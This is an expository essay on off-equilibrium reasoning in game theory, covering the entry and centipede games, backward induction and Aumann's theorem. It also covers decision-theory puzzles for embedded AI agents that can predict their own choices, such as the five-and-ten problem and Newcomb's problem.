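# Off-equilibrium reasoning in game theory and what it offers AI agents that can predict their own choices

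## Choices that rational players never make, and why they matter

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of several people, firms or other agents. Off-equilibrium reasoning is the part of it that deals with what players would believe and do at points in a game that they never reach if everyone plays as the theory predicts. The theory has to cover these points because players reject moves based on what would follow, so predicting what they will do requires predicting what would happen if they acted differently. People who design AI agents have run into a related difficulty, because an agent that can predict its own choice must still compare it with actions it is sure it will not take.

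### Trees, strategies and Nash equilibrium

When players move in turn, game theorists draw the game as a tree. Each node is a point where one player must move, and the branches from it are that player's possible actions. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. A player who is unsure what will happen compares actions by their average payoff, weighting each possible payoff by its probability. In both games below, everyone sees all earlier moves.

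Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every node at which the player has to move, including nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A player who moves first and third, and who plans to end the game with the first move, must still specify an action for the third. Osborne agrees with readers who find the term "strategy" inappropriate for this, and suggests two ways to interpret the extra action. It may be what the player would do after continuing the game by mistake, or what the other player would expect this one to do later. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues for something close to the second interpretation. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan and the considerations that make it optimal, and much confusion comes from treating it as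 only a plan.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

### The entry game

One firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to move into a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2, written (0, 2). If it enters, the incumbent can either fight, say with a price war that leaves both with losses (-1, -1), or accommodate the entrant and share the market (1, 1). This is a standard example, and *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses a version in which each firm ranks the outcomes as it does here.

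Each firm has two strategies, so the whole game fits in a small table, with the entrant's payoff first in each cell.

| | Incumbent: fight if entry occurs | Incumbent: accommodate if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant: enter | -1, -1 | 1, 1 |
| Entrant: stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

"Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 1 to -1 if it fought. "Stay out, fight" is also a Nash equilibrium. If the incumbent would fight, the entrant does better by staying out, which gives it 0, than by entering, which gives it -1. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 2 whatever it was planning to do, so it cannot gain by changing its plan. Staying out is a best reply even if the entrant is unsure, as long as it thinks the chance of a fight is at least one half, because entering then has an expected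 payoff of zero or less.

The trouble is easy to see on the tree. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent faces a choice between -1 and 1, and fighting makes no sense. The threat survives in the equilibrium only because nobody ever tests it. The usual defence of Nash equilibrium is that players with long experience of a game come to hold correct beliefs about each other, and Osborne points out that this defence fails here, since an entrant that always stays out never observes how the incumbent responds. Suppose entrants do come in now and then, by mistake or as an experiment. They would learn the response, but on those occasions the incumbent would do better to accommodate, and the equilibrium would come apart. (An incumbent that could bind itself in advance to fight would be playing a different game, and would do well in it, earning 2 instead of 1. The tree as drawn contains no such move.)

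Backward induction removes the empty threat by fixing the best move at the last nodes and working back to the first. At the last node, the incumbent accommodates because it gets 1 instead of -1. The entrant therefore enters, since entering leads to (1, 1) and staying out would give it 0.

The matching equilibrium concept is subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of the tree from some node onward, and a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Selten (1975) named the concept in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he explains that he had introduced the idea a decade earlier to exclude irrational behaviour in unreached subgames. He adds that subgame perfection cannot be detected in a table like the one above, because the table leaves out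 the order of moves.

Subgame perfection differs from Nash equilibrium only at off-path nodes, which are the nodes that play does not reach if everyone follows their equilibrium strategy. In any Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is already optimal at every node that play does reach. If a player could gain by changing course at one of those nodes, a strategy that included the change would have had a higher payoff from the start, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

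### A three-move centipede

The entry game involves one step of off-path reasoning. The centipede game, which goes back to Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), chains several such steps together. In the short version used here, Ann moves first and third, Bob moves second, and each move either stops the game or lets it continue. Ann's payoff is listed first in each pair.

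| Node | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover stops | If the mover continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves at node 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves at node 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 3, 1 | the game ends at 2, 4 |

The reasoning starts at node 3, where Ann gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so she stops. At node 2, Bob can take 2 now or continue and get 1 when Ann stops, so he stops as well. At node 1, Ann can take 1 now or continue and get 0 when Bob stops, so she stops. The game ends after one move with payoffs (1, 0), although both players would be better off at (3, 1) or (2, 4).

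Ann has four strategies, one for each pair of moves at nodes 1 and 3, and backward induction selects "stop, stop". The second "stop" is useless as an instruction, since she never reaches node 3 after stopping at node 1, but it is an essential part of the argument. Bob would stop at node 2 because he expects that Ann would stop at node 3, and Ann takes 1 at the outset because she expects that Bob would stop at node 2. Rubinstein has this sort of case in mind.

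Every Nash equilibrium of this game has Ann stopping at node 1, so subgame perfection changes the reasons for the outcome but not the outcome itself. If Ann's strategy is "stop, continue" and Bob's is "stop", neither can gain by switching, yet Bob's plan is a mistake because at node 2 he would take 2 when he could get 4 by continuing. The mistake doesn't lower his payoff because Ann stops before he can move.

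Letting the players be unsure of each other's choices shows how much depends on their beliefs about the unreached nodes. Suppose Bob, if he found himself at node 2, would assign probability q to Ann's continuing at node 3. Continuing is then worth 4q + (1 - q) = 1 + 3q to him and stopping is worth 2, so he continues if q is above one third. Suppose also that Ann assigns probability p to Bob's continuing at node 2. If she continues at node 1 and stops at node 3, she can expect 3p, against 1 for stopping at once, so she continues if p is above one third. Ann's move at node 1, the only move anyone ever observes, therefore depends on what she thinks Bob would do at node 2, and that depends on what she thinks he would expect her to do at node 3.

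Rosenthal doubted that people can or should be certain about such things. He proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's later moves, as they would to chance events. In his illustrative rule, a player chooses the better of two options with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. Under this rule, Ann stops at node 3 of the game above with probability 0.9. Continuing is then worth 1.3 to Bob instead of 1, and he stops with probability 0.78. Ann can expect at most 0.66 from continuing at node 1, so stopping is still her better move, though by a much smaller margin. In Rosenthal's longer game, the small doubts compound from node to node, until players near the start continue with certainty.

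### What the players must know about each other

The backward argument assumes that Ann and Bob are rational, meaning that each picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what they believe. It also assumes that they know about each other's rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains for a three-move centipede game. Bob must know that Ann is rational, or he could not count on her stopping at node 3. Ann must know that Bob is rational and that he knows she is rational. A longer tree requires more layers of such knowledge.

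To avoid counting layers, theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger assumption than everyone knowing that everyone is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, they all know that the others know it, they all know that the others know that, and so on.

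Using this assumption to solve the centipede is odd. It implies that Ann stops at node 1, so Bob never moves. But the argument for this depends on what Bob would choose at node 2 while still convinced that Ann is rational. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, trace the paradox of backward induction to this step, where the argument keeps an assumption at a node that the same assumption has helped to rule out. Theorists still dispute what common knowledge of rationality implies at such a node.

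### Probability zero

One might hope that the ordinary theory of learning from evidence would settle what Bob should think at node 2. That theory is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E into its probability afterwards:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Let E be the event that Ann continues at node 1, and let H be the hypothesis that she would also continue at node 3. Bob wants to know P(H | E), which is normally P(H and E) / P(E). If he was certain that Ann would stop at node 1, both of these probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. Multiplying instead of dividing doesn't help, because every probability q satisfies q × 0 = 0.

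Bob can calculate q as long as he gives Ann's continuing at node 1 some positive probability, however small. Suppose he gives it one chance in a thousand, and thinks that she would then continue again at node 3 one time in ten. Then q is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if we replace the thousand by a million. But if he gives her continuing at node 1 probability zero, q is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so we can't say whether it is above or below one third, the threshold for Bob's choice. If q is below one third, he stops, and Ann was right to take her 1. If it is above, he continues. If Ann had foreseen this, she would have continued too and collected 3, so Bob's original certainty that she would stop would have been mistaken.

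Something similar happens in richer versions of the entry game. Rasmusen (2006), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, considers an incumbent that does not know whether the entrant is strong or weak and initially thinks the two equally likely. Fighting earns it 60 against a weak entrant and nothing against a strong one, while giving way earns 50. If the incumbent expects both kinds to enter, it learns nothing from entry about the entrant's strength, so fighting is worth 30 on average and it gives way. Now suppose it expects both kinds to stay out. Entry then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not restrict what the incumbent would conclude from it, and we can assume it would believe an entrant to be strong with probability 0.1. Fighting would then be worth 54, so the incumbent would fight, and both kinds stay out. Rasmusen calls this equilibrium implausible, but it is consistent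 with the rules of probability. The modeler has to specify the missing conditional probabilities separately, as Dekel and Gul also note, and the prediction can depend on that choice.

Stalnaker (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberation of any kind involves reasoning about situations that the agent knows will never come about. An AI agent that is certain of its own choice must likewise work out what to expect from an impossible option, which is an available action that it gives probability zero or can prove it will not take. Bayes' rule fails here as it does when Bob has to make sense of a move by Ann that he had ruled out, except that the move this agent has ruled out is its own. The five-and-ten problem, a puzzle from AI theory, shows how badly such an agent can go wrong.

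## How an AI agent's own options become impossible

Impossible options are a particular concern for embedded agents, which model themselves as part of the world they act in. An agent outside its world could treat each action as an input and compare the results, but an embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world, which the agent may know before it acts.

### How an agent comes to know its own action

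The most basic reason is that a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers such a program making decisions in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate probabilistic description of the environment gives every other action probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that standard Bayesian theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a known program on a known input is a logical truth. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code therefore knows its own action, so it gives its other actions probability zero. Real agents fall short of this ideal, because they can have a program's full text without knowing what it will print, but they can find out what they will do in other ways.

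An agent can learn from experience to treat some of its own options as practically impossible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its self-model gives a probability for each action it might take next, and its environment model gives a probability for each observation that might follow. The agent updates both by Bayes' rule, treating its own past actions as evidence. The paper proves that if the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true combination of agent and environment, its predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of itself. If the agent always takes the same action in some kind of situation, it becomes almost certain that it will do so again.

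The probability of the other actions stays above zero if the agent keeps some hypothesis under which it might do anything, such as that it acts at random. Meulemans and colleagues have to make a similar assumption, which they call a grain of uncertainty, because the environment model would otherwise be undefined after any action that the self-model rules out.

An agent with a fully accurate self-model is an idealisation for now, and today's language models are far from it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of evaluations. Even when they saw the exact questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When they were instead given a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, while a different model reading the same record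 reached 0.28. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some earlier evidence on the other side, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Some researchers attribute this to similarity, since models are good at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most.

The last way an option can become impossible is through proof. An agent that can reason about programs can reason about its own program, and may be able to prove that it will not take some action. The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen when an agent reasons this way.

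### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant, who cite a 2013 note by Benya Fallenstein for the problem, write both the agent and its world as short programs. In slightly different notation, they look like this:

```
A():   (the agent)
    for a fixed length of time, look for proofs of statements like
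        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if one of the proofs has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():   (the universe)
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent and the universe are both programs, and each can refer to its own code and the other's through a standard programming technique called quining. The universe pays the agent the value of the bill it takes, either 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof that the 5 is worth more, and takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof and takes the 5, even though the 5 is worth less.

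The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can reason about what they themselves can prove, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. For any statement P, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P. Yet the system can prove this only when it can also prove P.

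The proof is short. It uses a statement S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P is true."

1. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Putting this together with S, it can prove P.
2. The system can follow that argument, so it can prove "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, it can also prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining the two gives "if S is provable, then P is true", which is S itself.
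4. The system has now proved S, so it can prove that S is provable, and P follows.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". This is how the agent comes to prove it:

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent will find a proof of P, unless it first finds a proof of some other statement that rates the 5 above the 10. In both cases it returns 5.
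2. If the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. If the agent returns 5, it does not return 10. In logic, an "if-then" statement whose "if" part is false counts as true, whatever comes after "then". The second half of P, "if the agent takes 10 it gets 0", is therefore true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing except the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it.
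5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds a proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.

(Because the search has a time limit, a strict version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and a limit that is high enough.)

Every step is valid. P is true as a statement of logic because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent can also prove the sensible "if I take 10, I get 10". The two statements are consistent, and together they imply only that it won't take the 10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses a logical "if-then" to predict what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a false claim about what an action would lead to, which the agent accepts because it won't take that action.

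Further thought doesn't help this agent, and experience won't correct it either, because it never takes the 10 and so never sees what would happen if it did. Similarly, the entrant that always stays out of the market never learns whether the incumbent would fight. But the entrant's belief is about another firm, which would have acted the same way whatever the entrant believed. This agent's belief about the 10 makes "I will not take the 10" true, which in turn makes the belief provable.

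People can have odd but harmless beliefs about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and, when asked what would happen if they took the $5, answers that they would have to be blind. The answer is absurd, but it makes the $5 look bad, and the person still takes the $10. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so the agent loses money.

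### Shorter proofs and a little uncertainty

The first step depends on the agent's code treating the two bills differently. A proof that favours the 5 makes it return 5, while a proof that favours the 10 has no effect. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that an agent that stops at the first proof favouring either bill couldn't take this step, because it can't prove that no proof favouring the 10 will turn up earlier. The objection is fair for such an agent, but it doesn't apply to the code above, where proofs favouring the 10 never stop the search. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 10 the default.

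The even-handed version of the agent takes whichever bill the first proof favours. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the 10 in this universe, because the universe's code directly shows that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10.

But spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose we replace the universe with a program that provably gives the same results but is much harder to work through. A correct proof gets longer because it has to trace what this program does after each action. A spurious proof can go through the agent's own code and skip most of those details, so it hardly grows, and it becomes the shorter of the two once the program is complicated enough. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly concludes that the correct proof will probably come first in simple cases, but that a spurious one becomes more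 likely as the universe gets more complicated.

Garrabrant also proposed an informal conjecture that proof length can tell real counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it using a universe in which one action yields 10 if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't, while any other action yields 5. The post gives a pair of statements for which the conjecture gets the wrong answer in this universe.

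Some other ways of searching avoid the trap. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it. In the five-and-ten problem, it would start with the outcome of 10 and find a proof that taking the 10 leads there. It could not be misled by a spurious proof that taking the 5 pays 10. If it found one, it would take the 5 and get 5, and the system would have proved something false. Because the algorithm performs the action that its proof is about, the "if" part of the proved statement is true and the outcome has to follow.

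With this method the agent chooses correctly, but only under strong assumptions. The algorithm needs to know whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always work out, and it cannot handle outcomes that depend on chance. Its conclusions about the actions it rejects can still be worthless. Soares and Fallenstein show this by using the same method to evaluate another program, which always returns "Low" in a setting where "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. Since one can prove that the program never returns "Med", one can also prove that if it did, it would earn 3, and the method may then recommend "Med" as the best choice.

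Another common suggestion is that no real agent is completely certain. It may know its own code perfectly, but it can't be sure the hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that if an agent is 95 per cent sure it is facing a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95 per cent. They add that even if uncertainty gives the agent some prediction about the action it doesn't expect to take, the prediction may be a bad one. For example, an agent that could only go right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits will expect going right to end badly.

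Demski and Garrabrant use this problem because it is simple. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet there is still no accepted account of how it should reason about the choice it doesn't make. They are not predicting that future machines will take the wrong bill because of a theorem.

### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

Most agents work with probabilities instead of proofs. A natural rule for them is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by asking what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. The value of action a is the average of the payoffs u(o) of the possible outcomes o, weighted by their probability given a:

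value of a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × u(o)

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, P(o given a) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as q was for Bob. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also use this rule, partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. To keep P(o given a) defined for every action, these agents need to be at least slightly uncertain about what they will do.

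*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle from philosophy, to show how the gap affects an agent's choices. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

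Eve follows evidential decision theory. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is full, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 1 per cent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 per cent chance of $1,000, which averages $11,000. She therefore takes one box, as long as she gives both choices some probability beforehand. If she gives one of them zero probability, its expected value is undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she leaves that choice out of the comparison.

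| Eve's prior probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | undefined | takes one box |
| between 0 and 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 | takes one box |
| 0 | undefined | $11,000 | takes both boxes |

In the top and bottom rows, Eve does what she was certain she would do, so she turns out to be right. Nothing she experiences would be evidence that the other row was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme enough beliefs about its own actions can make an agent of this kind do anything. The point doesn't depend on whether taking one box is right, which philosophers dispute. If Eve has to choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, she takes the $1.

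An obvious fix is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because it solves only the problem of the undefined value. The conditional probability still reflects whatever else would be true in the cases where the agent takes the action, including things the action doesn't cause.

An example with two hypotheses shows how hard such an error can be to correct. Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day, and both are genuine. It gives 99 per cent probability to the hypothesis that it always takes the 5 and both bills are genuine, and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it picks a bill at random and the ten-dollar bills are nearly always fake. To evaluate the 10, the agent conditions on taking it. This rules out the first hypothesis, under which it never takes the 10, and leaves only the second, under which the 10 is nearly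 always worthless, so the agent takes the 5.

The next day, the first hypothesis is even more probable, because it had predicted the 5 with certainty while its rival had given it a probability of one half. After ten days, the rival's probability has fallen to about one in 100,000, but it alone still determines the value the agent assigns to taking the 10. The agent's beliefs meet the condition for the convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues, because the true hypothesis had a probability of 99 per cent from the start. The agent's predictions of what will actually happen are excellent and improving, but the theorem gives no guarantee about its predictions for the bill it doesn't take.

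Causal decision theory avoids the division. It evaluates an action by setting that action in a model of causes and effects and changing only what the action would cause. For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that an agent using this rule values taking both boxes at exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability it gives to the opaque box being full. The agent can calculate this even if it is certain of its choice. But someone has to supply the causal model, including a clear boundary around "the agent's action", and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is straightforward when the agent is a collection of transistors inside the world it is modelling. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an alternative, functional decision theory, which changes the output of the agent's decision procedure and everything that depends on that output, such as an accurate prediction of it.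 This requires a model of those dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe how to obtain one as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### Three tests for a solution

These failures suggest three tests for any method of evaluating impossible options:

1. It gives every available option a defined value, including options that the agent is certain it won't take.
2. The value is right, meaning that it matches what the agent would get if it took the option.
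3. The value does not depend on which option the agent expects to take.

Evidential decision theory fails the first test whenever the agent is certain of its action. The agent with the two hypotheses passes the first test but fails the second, because it assigns the ten-dollar bill a definite but wrong value. The lopsided proof-searcher also fails the second test, because it values the ten-dollar bill at zero.

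In the five-and-ten problem, the right value for returning 10 is easy to find from outside. If we replace the agent with a program that always returns 10 and run the universe, it pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we can do this because we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. An embedded agent has to find that separation from inside. When others predict the agent's choice, even outsiders disagree about the right value. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists hold the contents of the opaque box fixed when they imagine a different choice, while functional decision theorists let the contents change with the choice. Whether a method passes the second test can therefore depend on one's view of what an action brings about.

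A method that gave the right values whatever the agent expected would pass the third test automatically. The test is still useful because a method can produce good choices by luck. Eve gets $990,000 on average if she starts certain that she will take one box, and someone who saw only that case might conclude that her method works. To apply the test, one changes the agent's expectations about its own action, keeps the rest of the problem the same, and checks whether any of the values change.

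## What common knowledge of rationality implies at nodes it rules out

An obvious way to value an excluded move is to deduce its consequences from the players' rationality. If Ann knows that Bob is rational, and knows what he knows about her, perhaps she can work out what he would do at a node she does not intend to reach. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s about how much can be deduced this way, often using the centipede game as an example.

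### The backward induction paradox

In the three-move centipede game, Ann can stop for payoffs of (1, 0). If she continues, Bob can stop for (0, 2). If he continues too, Ann can either stop for (3, 1) or continue, which ends the game at (2, 4). The backward induction paradox is that the argument for Ann stopping at once assumes Bob would still trust her rationality at node 2, even though her continuing would have given him a reason to doubt it.

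In this short game, the argument needs only a few layers of knowledge, and these cause no trouble because they don't require Bob to know what Ann knows. If Ann continued at node 1, Bob could suppose that she expects him to continue too. He could still count on her to stop at node 3, so he would stop at node 2.

Adding one more layer of knowledge, so that Bob also knows what Ann knows, undermines the reasoning that the earlier layers supported. Bob can now repeat Ann's reasoning and conclude that stopping is her only rational move at node 1, so he knows that play won't reach node 2. If it does, he must conclude that either Ann isn't rational or she doesn't know what he thought she knew. In both cases, their rationality is not common knowledge. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny made this argument in the late 1980s.

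In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, Bicchieri argues that assuming common knowledge makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in the tree. She also argues that backward induction doesn't need this assumption. The example fits that claim, since a few layers of knowledge are enough to make Ann stop.

Reny argued more generally in 1992 that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in games where backward induction play passes through every node. The entry game is one of these, because the entrant enters and the incumbent then accommodates, so play reaches both nodes. The centipede game is not, because backward induction ends play at the first node. This result concerns what the players can know at unreached nodes, and does not by itself give Ann a reason to continue.

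Ann can continue under common certainty of rationality. Dekel and Gul credit Reny (1993) and Elchanan Ben-Porath with showing that this condition does not imply backward induction. Certainty here means belief with probability 1, which, unlike knowledge, can be mistaken. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann will stop at once, because he thinks she expects him to stop. If she surprised him, he would take her for someone who always continues, so he plans to continue at node 2 in the hope of getting 4. Ann foresees this, so she continues at node 1, stops at node 3 and collects 3. Each of them does what is best given their beliefs. Although Bob is wrong about which rational player he is facing, each can be certain at the start that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

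Ken Binmore's 1987 paper started much of this debate. As he restates his argument in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen after a deviation. But a deviation would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence when deciding how to respond. Any adequate model of a player therefore has to cover irrational as well as rational behaviour.

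Binmore supports this with an equilibrium that backward induction rejects, in which Ann stops at node 1 and Bob would continue at node 2 with probability one third. This is also an equilibrium with the payoffs used here, since continuing at node 1 and stopping at node 3 gives Ann an expected payoff of 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as stopping at once. She plays as backward induction predicts, but continuing would be equally rational. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives us no reason to dismiss this equilibrium, but this does not prove that Ann would ever continue.

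### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann defended the opposite view in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees all earlier moves, play follows backward induction. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, set out the model and the complete proof. The model has three parts:

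1. There is a set of states, each of which stands for one way things might be.
2. Each state comes with a full strategy for every player, unreached nodes included.
3. Each player has a partition, which sorts the states into groups. At any state, the player knows which group it belongs to but can't tell the members of the group apart. A player's own strategy is the same throughout a group, so players always know their own plans.

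An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which Bob plans to stop at node 2. A player knows an event at a given state if the event includes every state in the player's group at that state. The true state is always in that group, so a player can't know anything false.

A player is rational at a node if there is no other strategy that the player knows would yield a higher payoff from that node onward. This definition is undemanding, since a player who thinks another strategy would very probably yield a higher payoff, but isn't sure, still counts as rational.

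The implications of common knowledge of rationality depend on which nodes the definition of rationality covers. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, defines substantive rationality as being rational at all of one's own nodes, even ones the player knows play won't reach. Material rationality applies only at the nodes that play does reach. In the entry game, suppose the entrant stays out because it knows that the incumbent would fight. The incumbent never moves, so material rationality allows its plan to fight, and two firms can play "stay out, fight" with common knowledge of their material rationality. Substantive rationality rules out the plan, because the incumbent knows that accommodating would give it a payoff of 1 instead of -1.

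The 1995 theorem uses substantive rationality. Write R for the event that all players are substantively rational, CK(R) for the event that R is common knowledge, and I for the event that every player's strategy is the backward induction strategy. If no player is ever indifferent between the outcomes of two different moves, then

CK(R) ⊆ I

which means that every state where rationality is common knowledge is a state where everyone's plans match backward induction, at unreached nodes too.

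The proof works back from the end of the tree, as backward induction does. At each node, we assume we have already shown that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction move at every later node. If rationality is common knowledge, the player who moves at this node knows it, and so knows what the later moves would be. Given those moves, the backward induction move gives a strictly higher payoff than any alternative. A player who planned something else would know of a better strategy, and so would not be rational. Repeating this step extends the result back to the first node.

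The assumptions are consistent. Apt and Simon point out that a model with a single state, in which everyone plans to follow backward induction, satisfies them.

The theorem avoids the paradox by evaluating Bob's plan for node 2 using what he knows at the start of play, including that Ann would stop at node 3. The model doesn't include what he would think if she continued at node 1. Binmore reports that Aumann insists the theorem doesn't cover what players would do if play left the backward induction path. Binmore replies that in that case the theorem can't explain why staying on the path is rational either, since we judge an action by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but objects that the model leaves out the thing in dispute.

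### Rationality only where play goes

Aumann's 1998 paper partly answers this objection by showing that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to make Ann stop at once in the centipede. The proof therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how players would behave at unreached nodes.

The argument starts from the latest node that play reaches across all the states in which material rationality is common knowledge. Suppose it is node 3. Ann would stop there, and Bob would know this in advance, so at node 2 he would know that continuing gets him 1 while stopping gets him 2. He would have stopped, and play could not have reached node 3. Now suppose the latest node is node 2. Play goes no further, so Bob stops, and Ann knows at node 1 that continuing gets her 0. She would have stopped, so play could not have reached node 2 either, and the latest node must be node 1.

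This proof works from what must have happened before a node, whereas the usual one works from what would happen after it. It also proves less, because it establishes what Ann does at node 1 but not what Bob would do at node 2. Bob could plan to stop or continue, and if Ann is unsure which, she doesn't know of anything better than stopping. The proof depends on the centipede's payoffs, and Aumann notes that common knowledge of material rationality does not always lead to the backward induction outcome, as the entry game showed.

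The result requires knowledge in the strict sense, and Aumann warns against replacing this with belief of probability 1. In the earlier example, Bob was certain that Ann would stop at node 1, but he was wrong, so he didn't know it.

The other detail is when Bob has the knowledge. Aumann gives a three-state example, which works with the payoffs used here.

| State | Ann's plan at nodes 1 and 3 | Bob's plan at node 2 | States Ann can't rule out | States Bob can't rule out |
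|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | continue, stop | continue | α | α, β |
| β | stop, continue | continue | β, γ | α, β |
| γ | stop, continue | stop | β, γ | γ |

In state α, Bob continues at node 2 and gets 1, although he could have had 2. At the start of play, he doesn't know that this is a mistake, because for all he knows the state is β, in which Ann would continue at node 3 and he would get 4. But Ann stops at node 1 in β, so if play reaches node 2, Bob can rule out β and knows that he should stop. If we judge him by what he knows at the start, he counts as materially rational, and the theorem fails. Aumann therefore judges players at each node by what they know after learning that play has reached it.

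Here Bob's new information only narrows down the possibilities he already considered. If he had been sure from the start that Ann would stop at node 1, learning that she continued would contradict all of them, and his partition would not determine what he should believe next.

### Stalnaker's reply

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1998) argues in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and their policy for revising those beliefs after a surprise. Partition models cannot represent such a policy. *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* points out that these models represent players as if they were certain only of necessary truths and the contents of their own minds. Such a player could be certain that another player is rational only if the other player's rationality were a necessary truth.

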